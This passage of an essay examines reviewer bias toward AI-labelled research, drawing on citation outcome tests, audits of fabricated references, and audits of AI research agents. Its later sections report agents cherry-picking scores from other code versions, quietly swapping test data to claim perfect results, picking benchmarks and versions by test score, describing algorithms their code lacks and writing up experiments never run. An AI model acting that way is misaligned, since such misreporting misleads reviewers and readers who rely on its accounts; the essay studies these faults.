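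Names also affected who agreed to review. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Those who accepted after seeing Inoua's name reviewed the paper less harshly than those who saw it only on the manuscript. In a comparison between them and the fully blind group, the penalty for the unknown author was no longer statistically significant.

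### Judging reviewers by what happens later

Testing whether reviewers were right requires following the papers after review. Economists use an outcome test for this kind of question. If a bank's loans to one group default less often than its loans to another, the bank may have required more of the first group before lending. Similarly, if one group's papers later do better than another group's papers with equal scores, reviewers may have held the first group to a higher standard.

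Card, DellaVigna and colleagues (2019) applied this reasoning to nearly 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals in *Are Referees and Editors in Economics Gender Neutral?* They measured success by the number of citations a paper went on to receive, whether or not the journal accepted it. They first checked whether male referees (the journals' term for reviewers) were harder on women's papers than female referees were, and found no difference. But this comparison would not reveal a bias that male and female referees shared.

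Citations suggested that women faced a higher bar. Among papers with similar referee evaluations and other characteristics, those by women received about 25% more citations than those by men. Editors mostly followed the referees. If they had picked papers to maximise expected citations, they would have invited revisions of 18.5% of the refereed papers by all-female teams, rather than 12.3%. Most papers by women have male co-authors, so the effect on a typical female economist is smaller. The journal version of *Are Referees and Editors in Economics Gender Neutral?* puts it at 1.7 percentage points for papers with female authors.

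Referees may have been stricter with women, but Card and colleagues give another possible explanation. Women in their sample tended to write papers with more data and less formal theory, and such papers attract more citations. Perhaps referees undervalue that kind of work whoever writes it. In a smaller sample of 1,719 published papers, adjusting for content reduced the citation advantage of women's papers from about 13% to 9%, but both estimates are too uncertain to show which explanation is right.

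Card and DellaVigna (2020) developed this approach in *What Do Editors Maximize?* and found that referees' recommendations strongly predict citations. In the later study, an author's earlier publications also strongly predicted citations, even after accounting for the referees' evaluations. Read as an outcome test, this suggests that referees are too hard on well-published authors, whereas the WSDM and Nobel experiments suggest that reviewers favour famous ones. Both could be true if reviewers give credit for a strong record, but less than later citations would justify. Famous authors may also be cited more because of their fame.

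### Two ways the test can mislead

The simplest outcome test compares the average success of accepted papers, but a bar only affects papers close to it. Suppose a reviewer accepts human papers that have at least a 50% chance of being sound but demands at least 60% from AI papers, because she dislikes them. She receives 100 of each:

| Papers | Number | Chance that each is sound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
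| Strong human papers | 80 | 0.9 | Accept |
| Borderline human papers | 20 | 0.5 | Accept |
| Strong AI papers | 50 | 0.7 | Accept |
| Borderline AI papers | 50 | 0.5 | Reject |

Of the human papers she accepts, 82% are sound, compared with 70% of the AI papers. Anyone applying an outcome test to these averages would conclude that she was too easy on AI papers, yet she rejected 50 AI papers that were exactly as good as 20 human papers she accepted. If she dropped her prejudice and accepted those 50 as well, only 60% of her accepted AI papers would be sound, and on this test she would appear to favour AI even more.

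The averages are misleading because most of the human papers are far above her bar for acceptance, so they raise the human average without showing where the bar is. It is more useful to compare the weakest papers she accepts from each group, which have a 50% chance of being sound if a human wrote them and 70% if an AI did. Economists who study bail decisions have found ways to isolate such borderline cases by comparing strict judges with lenient ones.

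Card and colleagues reduce the problem by also following rejected papers and by comparing papers with similar evaluations. But papers with similar evaluations can still differ in quality. In the earlier example, a blind reviewer approved 65 papers by famous authors, of which 92% were good, and 45 by other authors, of which 67% were good. An outcome test would suggest that she held famous authors to a higher standard, although she didn't know who wrote the papers.

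As with the discount for AI papers, whether a reviewer is wrong to let an author's name affect her score depends on whether the score should grade the manuscript or predict how good the work will turn out to be. The outcome test treats scores as predictions, so a blind reviewer can fail it simply because she doesn't know who wrote the paper.

Citations also come from people, who may share the referees' biases. Card and colleagues surveyed 141 economists, who believed on average that women's papers receive about 6% fewer citations than equally good papers by men. If they are right, a woman's paper with 25% more citations than a man's is about 33% ahead after correcting for the bias (1.25 divided by 0.94), and the uncorrected comparison understates how much higher the standard was for her paper. Citations probably overstate the quality of famous authors' papers, since their names attract readers.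 In the worst case, readers and referees neglect the same papers for the same bad reason, and the low citation counts seem to support the referees' judgment.

### From names to AI labels

An AI-use statement usually stays on a paper after publication, so citation counts would be a poor test of how well reviewers judged AI work. Readers who distrust AI might cite the paper less even if every result was correct. Verified correctness is a better measure because it doesn't depend on the paper's popularity. Researchers could also use it to test whether blind or source-labelled ratings better predict which papers are sound, which the WSDM experiment couldn't do.

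The earlier experiments also offer practical lessons for studying AI labels. Researchers should keep the label out of the invitation, because people who dislike AI might decline, leaving reviewers who are less opposed to it. They can also withhold a true fact, as the Nobel experiment did, instead of inventing a false one. If an AI agent really did run a paper's experiments, one group of reviewers can read the authors' statement saying so while another reads the same paper without it. This design would follow Tomkins and colleagues' rule of not lying to any participant.

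The size of the name effect varies a lot. An experiment with 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*, summarised by Tomkins and colleagues, found that hiding names made no significant difference to authors at the top or bottom institutions, while those in the middle did better when reviewers could see who they were. *The present and future of peer review*, a 2025 review of the evidence, describes biases of this kind as highly sensitive to context. A rise of 17 percentage points in rejections for an unknown economist therefore can't be used to predict what would happen to a paper by an AI agent.

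A more basic difference is that a name identifies a person with a record, whereas an AI label describes how somebody produced the work. A reviewer will learn about as much from Smith's 54,000 citations next year as now. The error rate of AI research can change whenever a company releases a new system, and it also depends on how closely the authors supervised the system.

Any outcome test of AI papers therefore goes out of date quickly. Card and colleagues allowed at least a year and a half for citations to build up. After a similar delay, a test could correctly find that reviewers had judged AI papers accurately, but the systems that produced those papers might no longer be in use. Combining several years of papers would give a larger sample, but it could hide reviewers' errors. Suppose 40% of AI papers are sound in one year and 60% in the next, with equal numbers of papers in each. A reviewer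 who assumes 50% in both years will look perfectly accurate over the two years together, although she was too trusting in the first year and too harsh in the second.

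## Fabricated references from 2023 to 2026

Researchers have counted fabricated references more thoroughly than any other AI fault, so these references are the clearest example of how a base rate can justify rating AI-labelled research lower, and of how quickly that rate can go out of date. A language model writes by producing likely sequences of words, so it can combine a likely title, authors and journal into a citation for a paper that doesn't exist. This is called a fabricated or "hallucinated" reference. Auditors can check millions of references without understanding the research, because they only need to establish whether each cited work exists.

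### How many there are

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers, where researchers post work without waiting for peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Some real references fail to match because the source is obscure or software misreads the title, so Zhao and colleagues measured how often this happened before ChatGPT and counted only the excess over that rate as hallucinated. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN (social sciences and law). If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. This method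 estimates a total and can't show which references are false.

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, identified individual cases. They checked the 97.1 million references in the open-access part of PubMed Central that carried a PubMed number, which identifies an article in the main biomedical database. They called a reference fabricated if its number belonged to a different article and the cited title appeared in none of four databases. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one. The rate for 2025 was one in 458, and for early 2026 (up to the seventh week) it was one in 277. Three reviewers checked 500 entries, and their results suggested that about nine in ten of the references flagged as fabricated really were. Topaz and colleagues did not measure how many fabricated references they missed.

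The audit by Topaz and colleagues may have missed most fabricated references. It found 51 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. The papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled from PubMed Central have about 51 references each, so their excess of 0.27% amounts to roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's news report about the audit, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, suggests one reason for the gap: the audit skipped references without a PubMed number, and the most blatant fakes probably don't have one. The higher estimate may also be too high, because if researchers started citing more real but obscure sources after 2022, Zhao and colleagues would have counted some of those as hallucinated.

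Two counts of NeurIPS 2025 papers with fabricated references also disagree. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and false references, scanned 4,841 accepted papers. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, list 100 invented references in 51 of them, or about 1% of the papers. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, report that about 5% of NeurIPS 2025 papers have at least two likely fabricated references. Their figure is about five times higher, although requiring two references instead of one should have made it lower.

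The main reason is probably that GPTZero did not publish everything it found. Shmatko and colleagues report finding hundreds of invented references and list 100 that a person confirmed, so 51 papers is a minimum. They also left out errors that a human might plausibly make. Russinovich and colleagues ignored small slips such as a wrong year, but counted every nonexistent work and every substantially wrong author list, whatever the cause.

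Their figure could also be too high, because it includes likely cases found by their software, RefChecker. If the software wrongly flagged 7 in every 1,000 sound references, about 5% of papers with 50 references would have two or more false alarms, enough to account for the entire result. But false alarms alone probably don't explain it, because the rate rose at several conferences after ChatGPT appeared, and some papers had five or more bad references.

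Smaller audits also found a rise. Nature (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from three computer science conferences, where the share with a potentially invented reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 verified cases in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a conference on teaching computer science, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

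### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

A reviewer who finds an invented reference can be fairly sure that someone used AI carelessly. Topaz and colleagues mention other possible causes, namely deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research), and they couldn't determine the cause of any particular case from their audit. But the rise since 2023 allows a rough estimate of how common other causes are. If they produced all the cases in 2023 and have not become more common, they account for only about a tenth of the affected papers in early 2026.

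A reviewer who reads that the authors used AI has little reason to expect an invented reference. Suppose that half of biomedical papers now use AI and that every paper with an invented reference is among them. Out of 277,000 papers, 1,000 have an invented reference and 138,500 used AI, so about one AI-assisted paper in 138 (0.7%) has an invented reference.

People who confuse the two will think a large discount is justified when it isn't. Using the earlier conversion of one point per 25 percentage points of lost confidence, a rate of 0.7% would justify taking off only 0.03 points, even if an invented reference made a paper worthless. Argon took off 0.48 points when it read that an AI agent had run the experiments.

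The result depends heavily on which audit she believes. If one paper in twenty has the fault, as Russinovich and colleagues estimate for NeurIPS, and half of the papers used AI, one AI-assisted paper in ten has it. On the same assumptions, the discount would be 0.4 points, close to Argon's. The discount would be larger if fewer papers used AI, because the same number of faulty papers would make up a larger share of the AI-assisted ones.

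"Papers that used AI" is also a very mixed class. The risk of citing a paper that doesn't exist is high for someone who asks a chatbot for twenty references and low for someone who asks it to correct her grammar. Zhao and colleagues found that, on arXiv, senior authors whose papers had hallucinated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors. Small teams had higher rates of hallucinated references than large ones. A reviewer who discounts AI-assisted papers because of this base rate could use the same argument to discount papers by beginners, including those who never used AI.

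A reviewer can check for invented references by looking them up instead of relying on a base rate. Once she has found them all, the AI label gives her no further reason to worry that one is invented. But reviewers often don't check. Zhao and colleagues examined the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

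Software that checks references can flag many sound ones. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 bad references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. At those rates, on ordinary arXiv papers, where about 0.4% of references are invented, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be for an invented reference. Russinovich and colleagues got far fewer flags in their own audit, which ran a web search on doubtful cases and cost about 4 cents per paper in one scan. Badalova and Mayr conclude that a person should check whatever the tools flag.

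### What an invented reference says about the rest of a paper

An invented reference is a small error in itself, but it matters more if it means the authors didn't check their data or code either. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, asks what one can conclude from such a reference about the quality of the rest of the paper.

In a statement quoted by Goldman (2026) in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, the NeurIPS board says that fabricated references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Authors may have described a real work to a language model and asked it to format the reference. Something like this happened with one paper, whose authors replied to GPTZero's published list with the reference they had meant to give, a real paper with the same first author but a different title.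 GPTZero's software classed only about half of the affected papers as likely AI-generated or heavy in AI use, which is also consistent with some authors writing the paper themselves and using a model for the bibliography.

Others think one invented reference is reason enough to distrust a paper. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article, who finds such references every week when reviewing, takes them as proof that the authors have neither read the works they cite nor written the paper. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the number and role of the fabricated references matter. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated, but 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. He thinks many of these were honest mistakes by people who didn't check what an AI gave them.

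Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had screened and rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators don't systematically check references, so they must have rejected most of these manuscripts for other reasons. This suggests that hallucinated references tend to accompany other problems.

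This does not yet show that the results are wrong. Moderators may reject a manuscript because it reads like AI text, and such manuscripts also have more invented references. The pattern is weaker in published papers. Zhao and colleagues found clearly fewer hallucinated references in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and clearly more in the least influential tenth, but no steady trend in between. Russinovich and colleagues found likely invented references even in award-winning papers. These audits checked references, not results. To learn how well invented references predict unreliable findings, someone would have to rerun the analyses in papers with and without them and compare how many fail.

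Even without that test, we can see why a bad reference should affect a reviewer more than a clean list. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that 70% of authors check their work carefully, and that fabricated references appear in 1% of careful authors' papers and 10% of careless authors' papers. A reviewer who finds one should raise her estimate that the authors were careless from 30% to 81%. If she finds none, her estimate should only fall to 28%, because 90% of careless authors' papers have none either. Checking the bibliography is worthwhile for catching bad references, but a clean one is almost no evidence that the authors were careful with the rest of the paper.

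### Fabrication rates by model

Besides auditing submitted and published papers, researchers have asked language models directly for references and checked the answers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) summarises an early test from 2023, in which Walters and Wilder asked two OpenAI models for short literature reviews on 42 topics. They checked all 636 references by hand and found that 55% of those from GPT-3.5 were fabricated, compared with 18% from GPT-4.

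Naser's own audit covered ten newer models from several companies, which produced 69,557 references in four academic fields without being able to search for them. He counted a reference as real if its title, authors and year closely matched a database record. He also reported results under a looser rule. The table pairs older models with newer ones, and smaller models with larger ones of the same generation:

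| Comparison | Fabricated, strict matching | Fabricated, looser matching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini → GPT-5-mini (newer) | 45.3% → 11.4% | 16.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 → Haiku 4.5 (newer) | 48.8% → 56.8% | 19.2% → 22.8% |
| GPT-5-nano → GPT-5-mini (larger) | 23.3% → 11.4% | 17.8% → 9.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout → Llama 4 Maverick (larger) | 49.4% → 33.5% | 18.0% → 11.8% |

The looser figures are probably closer to the truth. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that passed only the looser rule, and it judged 71 of them real. Under the looser rule, GPT-5-mini invented a little over half as many references as its predecessor, a much smaller improvement than under the strict rule. Claude Haiku got slightly worse under either rule. A reviewer therefore can't assume that each new version is more reliable than the last.

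The fabrication rate depended as much on the task as on the model. For all ten models, it was 12 to 24 percentage points higher when Naser asked for recent work than when he asked for classic papers. He thinks this is because classic papers appear more often in the models' training data. Under strict matching, the rate was 26.6% for AI and language processing and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser also cites a study of mental health topics in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depression and 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders. When Naser asked the same kinds of question without requesting references, the models gave no references in 3,030 answers.

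The fabrication rate can also depend on how an author uses a model. Naser could match 88.9% of references to a real work when a model gave them in at least two of three attempts, compared with 28.6% when they appeared only once. An author who asks several times and keeps the repeated answers will therefore have a much smaller share of fabricated references than one who copies the first answer.

Search tools should help even more, because a model that looks up a paper can copy its details instead of recalling them. Neither Naser nor Walters and Wilder compared the same model with and without search, so we can't tell from their work how large the improvement is. Their rates describe models working from memory and shouldn't be applied to a research agent that can query a database. At a fabrication rate of 9.3%, an unchecked list of 20 references would contain at least one fabricated reference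 about 86% of the time, if the errors were independent. Published papers contain far fewer, presumably because authors find most references themselves, use search tools or remove the bad ones.

Yet fabricated references became more common while search tools were spreading. Zhao and colleagues date the steepest rise to mid-2024 and saw no sign of it levelling off. They suggest that AI search and research assistants may have contributed by making it easy to generate citations automatically. Wider use could also explain the rise. If models invent references half as often, but authors take four times as many references from them and check them no more carefully, the number of invented references in papers doubles.

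Two reviewers could both have outdated beliefs and err in opposite directions. One remembers that GPT-3.5 made up more than half of its references and expects the same of a current system, while the other remembers that invented references were almost unknown in published papers in 2023 and doesn't check. Naser's figures are also becoming outdated. The newest Haiku he tested was 4.5, while Leysen and colleagues used Haiku 5.5 as a reviewer.

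### Why reviewers may not learn

Reviewers would correct these beliefs if they regularly found out how AI-assisted papers turned out. Suppose a reviewer thinks 40% of papers by AI agents are sound, when the true figure has risen to 60%, and she accepts only papers she thinks are probably sound. If she rejects every AI-labelled paper unread, she won't learn that most of them are sound, and her estimate could stay at 40% for years, however good the papers become.

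A reviewer who is too trusting has a better chance of learning that she is wrong. If she accepts papers because she believes 60% are sound when only 40% are, some of them will fail in public. But she can learn from those failures only if somebody notices and reports them. According to Retraction Watch, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers in which Topaz and colleagues found fabricated references.

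Reviewers also get a distorted picture of AI-assisted research from the papers they recognise. Suppose 50 papers used AI without saying so, and 5 of them contain an obviously invented reference. A reader who spots AI use only through such mistakes will know of five AI-assisted papers, all of them faulty, when the true rate is one in ten. She won't count the other 45 as successes for AI, because she thinks people wrote them unaided. Disclosure would correct her impression, but only if she read the disclosed papers before judging them.

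To learn, she would need to review some labelled papers in full, whatever she expected of them, and later find out which were sound. Even then, she could update too slowly. Suppose her 40% estimate comes from 20 papers, 8 of them sound, and 12 of the next 20 she follows turn out to be sound. If she pools all 40, her estimate rises only to 50%, because half of her evidence concerns systems that authors no longer use. Giving the older papers less weight would bring her estimate closer to 60%, although an estimate from so few papers would be unreliable.

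### When trust is out of date

A belief about AI that is accurate for one system or task can also be too favourable for another. An author who tests GPT-5-mini and finds few invented references might conclude that "GPT-5" can be trusted, but on the looser figures GPT-5-nano invents almost twice as many. Someone who relaxed her checks after upgrading from Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5, assuming the newer model was better, would have let through more errors than before. An AI researcher who tries a model on her own field might trust it too much in structural engineering, where Naser found nearly twice the rate of invented references.

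Progress on invented references could encourage the same mistake, because other citation faults may not decline as fast. Zhao and colleagues consider invented titles the easiest form of the problem to detect. They think authors more often cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't make, and no reliable tool yet detects this. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are the bigger problem. A model with good search tools could produce a list in which every reference exists but several don't support the text. A reviewer who learned in 2024 to spot careless AI use by its invented references would find nothing wrong with that list. She could learn even less from it about experiments that an AI had run on its own.

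## Errors that a manuscript does not show

A reviewer can look up a suspicious reference in a minute, but someone has to open the code and run it to check whether it produces the score in the results table and contains the algorithm that the methods section describes. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) did this in *ScientistOne* for 75 papers that AI systems had produced, from the literature search to the finished manuscript.

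### Checking papers against their code

Meng and colleagues, who work at Google, gave five research systems the same five problems in computer engineering, such as reducing the cost of sending data across cloud networks. Each system attempted each problem three times, producing 15 papers. All five systems ran on the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers then applied four checks. To verify scores, they reran the submitted code with the official scoring program and compared the result with the score in the paper, allowing a difference of 1%, or more if the program's results varied between runs. They excluded one problem from this check because its scores depend on the computer's speed. To find specification violations, they had language models read the code and vote on whether it broke the rules of the task, for instance by storing the answers to known test cases. To verify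 references, they searched academic databases for every cited work and had a language model judge close but inexact matches. To check method-code alignment, they had language models compare the methods section with the code and vote on whether the two described the same algorithm, and a paper could pass this check even if it left out details.

| System | Scores that reproduced | Papers whose code broke the rules | Invented references | Papers whose method matched the code |
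|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Only 42% of scores reproduced in the two worst systems. DeepScientist invented 21% of its references. In systems other than ScientistOne, the share of papers whose method matched the code ranged from 20% to 80%.

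A score can fail to reproduce without being false. Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because the system hadn't included the helper files they needed, and some of its scores differed only because of random variation. The failures of AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, are more worrying. In four of its seven failures, the model writing the paper took the score from a different version of the code. One paper reported 25.39 for code that scored 22.79. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, although in one of the four cases the paper reported a worse score than its code produced.

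Mismatches between the described method and the code often came from how the system divided the work. AutoResearchClaw's writing stage had no access to the program's logic, so it invented algorithm names and descriptions from records of the experiments. Even ScientistOne, which checks its own claims before finishing, described one program as a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" that used a language model to guide its search. The program was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model.

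A reviewer could have learned little about these faults from the model's name, since all five systems used the same model. This is clearest in the references. AI Scientist-v2 and ScientistOne took theirs from database searches and invented none out of 496, while DeepScientist and AI-Researcher relied on the model's memory and invented 63 out of 423. The systems differ in other ways too, but they allow a comparison with and without search, which the audits of references from memory did not include.

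### How far to trust the audit

Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne, the system that came out best. They designed it to trace every claim to a source, and their tests included whether claims could be traced this way. They also had to adapt the other systems to problems those systems weren't built for. AI Scientist-v2 was built to train neural networks, and they attribute most of its rule-breaking and part of its poor method-code result to this mismatch. They advise leaving it out when comparing systems on those two checks. The ranking therefore deserves less trust than the finding that finished papers often did not match their own code.

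Using language models as judges adds some error. People confirmed every fault flagged in the first three checks, but only a sample of the method-code verdicts. Faults that the judges missed could also go uncounted. For example, one DeepScientist paper used the same trick as the AI-Researcher paper that broke the rules, but only two of the five judges noticed, so the table counts it as clean.

Meng and colleagues also had an AI reviewer rate the papers. It accepted only 9 of the 75 and gave much better marks for clarity than for soundness, so good prose did not fool it completely. But papers by AI Scientist-v2 and DeepScientist both averaged 2.5 out of 10, although DeepScientist's scores reproduced more than twice as often. (Its invented references may have cost it points.)

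Sakana's first AI Scientist, announced in 2024, had similar problems when Beel and colleagues tested it in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025). According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), coding errors stopped 5 of its 12 proposed experiments, and 4 of the 7 papers it finished contained wrong or invented numerical results. Seven papers by a system that old don't show what a reviewer should expect now, but Meng and colleagues found that a later version, running on a 2026 model, reported numbers that didn't match the code.

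### Results chosen after the fact

Code and paper can agree and the result can still mislead, if the system tried many things and reported the one that looked best. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four faults of this general kind in two systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2:

- choosing easy benchmarks, the standard datasets on which researchers compare methods
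- data leakage, which means letting a model train on the data that will later test it
- reporting whichever measure of success is most flattering
- post-hoc selection, which means running several versions and picking the one with the best test result

The researchers invented a task so that the systems couldn't rely on memorised answers. The systems had to write programs that sorted strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule.

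Neither system trained on the test data, and Luo and colleagues found no sign that either picked measures to make its results look better. Agent Laboratory mostly chose whatever came first in its instructions. It took the first four benchmarks from a list of 20 in 82% of cases. But AI Scientist-v2 chose easy benchmarks more often when it could see how well earlier methods had scored on them. In that case, 47% of its choices came from the easiest group, compared with 18% when it couldn't see those scores.

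In their test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so a properly tested program could get only about 80% or 70% right. AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had often replaced the data with a smaller sample or with examples of its own, and some of its papers didn't mention this, so a reader would see only an excellent result.

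The researchers tested for post-hoc selection by showing each system's selection step five versions of a project. When the training, validation and test results agreed, AI Scientist-v2 never picked the weakest version. When the researchers swapped the test scores to give the version with the worst training and validation results the best test score, it picked that version 49% of the time. Researchers keep test data aside for one final, independent check. A system that uses test scores to choose a winner will often choose a version that scored well by chance, and a paper that describes only that version does not reveal that there were others.

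### An auditor with only the paper

Luo and colleagues also tested how well a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four faults. For each fault, they collected 200 projects, half of which had it, and asked the model to identify which ones did. The model was right 51.4% of the time when it had only the paper, and 74.0% when it also had the logs and code. Liu and colleagues, who cite a 2026 version of the work, give these figures as 53.7% and 81.5%.

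Both of the lower figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, since half of the projects had the fault. In the 2025 version, the model with only the paper flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the clean ones, so a flag was almost no evidence of a fault. With logs and code, it flagged 78% of the faulty projects and 30% of the clean ones. Those flags are far more useful, but an editor who rejected every flagged paper would still reject nearly a third of the clean ones.

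The experiment may underestimate how well faults can be detected from a paper alone. Luo and colleagues inserted some faults by hand because the systems rarely or never produced them. To create cases of data leakage, they changed the code and the logs. If they left the paper unchanged, no reader could have found the fault there. But post-hoc selection, which both systems did unprompted, was also hard to detect from the paper alone, at 53.5%. The auditor was a small model from 2025, so a human specialist or a newer model might notice more.

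Liu and colleagues describe a harder test of reviewers who see only text, a study called BadScientist in which AI agents wrote up experiments they had never run. Some AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of the resulting papers. A few reviewers raised concerns about integrity but still recommended acceptance.

### When the faults are on the page

Reviewers can see many weaknesses in AI research without an audit. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' versions on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject").

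The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and there were no blind ratings for comparison, so we can't tell how much the label contributed to their ratings. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own approach, which would have counted against a rival human team too. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

The label probably doesn't explain the whole verdict. The reviewers gave specific reasons that other people can check, for example that an agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal could work. An AI reviewer that saw only the PDF made many of the same criticisms and didn't accept either paper in any round of revision. This is limited support, because the AI reviewer had no good paper to judge and might reject everything. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. NeurIPS would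 have rejected both papers unread anyway, because they exceeded its nine-page limit.

Kirgis and colleagues also read the agents' code and the records of their work, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence went the other way. One wrote a script that reproduced every result in its paper. The agents' research was poor, but they reported it honestly, and a blind reviewer could have seen that it was poor. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, written by the builders of a six-agent research system, reports similar weaknesses, including experiments run only once, so that nobody could tell a real effect from luck.

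A reviewer who has marked a paper down for its weak design shouldn't take off more because AI papers often have weak designs. That would count the same fault twice. The discount for the AI label should cover only the faults she would still miss after reading carefully, so the overall failure rate of AI research is a poor guide to how large the discount should be.

### How often do human papers fail?

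Every paper in these audits came from an AI system, although Meng and colleagues say their standard applies equally to human authors. Even an accurate error rate for AI papers can't by itself justify rating them lower, because that depends on how much higher the rate is than the rate for human papers.

If we leave out AI Scientist-v2, as Meng and colleagues advise, 26 of the remaining 60 papers (43%) described a different algorithm from the one in their code. If such a mismatch makes a paper worthless, and a reviewer again takes off one point for every 25 percentage points of lost confidence, the deduction that the AI label justifies depends on how many human papers have the same fault. It is 1.3 points if 10% do and about 0.1 if 40% do.

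*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites two of the best-known figures for human research, and both are poor. A large project in 2015 replicated only 36% of psychology studies, and in a survey of 1,500 scientists, over 70% said they had failed to reproduce someone else's experiment. Neither figure measures how often research contains errors that the manuscript does not show.

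The psychologists' 36% comes from a much harder test than AutoResearchClaw's 42%, so comparing the two doesn't show that people do no better. The psychologists repeated whole studies with new participants, and an honest, careful study can fail that test by chance. Meng and colleagues only reran the same program on the same problem. The survey's 70% is a share of scientists, not papers, so it includes someone who reproduced nineteen experiments and failed with one.

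Evidence about human researchers' code is more relevant. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) examined published computer security papers, and the code appears not to have run for almost 60% of those analysed, though the wording leaves the exact share unclear. Papers by humans might therefore fail score verification as often as AutoResearchClaw's did, and for the same mundane reasons, such as missing files.

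Papers by humans in good journals can also contain errors that readers can't see in the text. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One scientist praised an AI reviewer for finding a bias in a paper's code that "no other reviewer could have found from reading the manuscript alone". This is one expert's opinion of one paper, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

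Meng and colleagues' own paper has a mistake of the kind they audit, though this one is visible in the manuscript. They write that all the systems matched or beat human experts on all five problems, but in their results table the human solution to the cloud problem costs 626, while AutoResearchClaw's costs 690 and AI-Researcher's costs 734.

Direct comparisons between AI and human work are rarer. Mo cites a 2025 study in which 35% of AI-written code was less robust than human code, mostly because it didn't check for unusual cases. Robustness matters more in a product than in an experiment that runs once on known data.

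Running the same four checks on human papers could fill the gap, starting with work on the same five problems. The judges shouldn't know who wrote which paper, and people would need to confirm the judges' verdicts. *scicode-lint* (2026), an automated checker for faults in scientific code, was 97.7% accurate on its makers' test files but only 62% on code from published papers. A tool that is wrong this often could easily report a difference between human and AI code that reflects only their style.

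### What the blind reviewer leaves out

Even without a human rate, we can work out how much a careful reading should change a reviewer's mind. Suppose that half of AI papers and a fifth of human papers have one of Luo and colleagues' four faults. Both rates are invented. A reviewer who is as good at finding the faults as their auditor goes through one paper of each kind and finds nothing wrong:

| | Chance of a fault before checking | After checking the paper alone | After checking paper, logs and code |
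|---|---|---|---|
| AI paper | 50% | 49% | 24% |
| Human paper | 20% | 19% | 7% |

Reading the paper barely changes the reviewer's estimate of how likely it is to contain faults that the manuscript doesn't show. That estimate comes almost entirely from the base rate, which depends on who did the work. A blind reviewer would have to give both papers the same estimate, so hiding the source removes her most useful evidence about these faults.

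This supports a discount only if the two base rates differ. The label "AI" is also crude, because it would cover both ScientistOne and AutoResearchClaw, although the method matched the code in 14 of one system's papers and 3 of the other's. In these audits, nobody checked the results before the systems finished their papers, whereas many authors who disclose using an agent say they reviewed each step.

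Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require and audit the logs and code of AI-generated papers. In the example, this would cut the justified difference between the two papers from 30 percentage points to 16, without requiring anyone to ignore the source. It would also make it practical for reviewers with doubts to check the work, as Leysen and colleagues advise.

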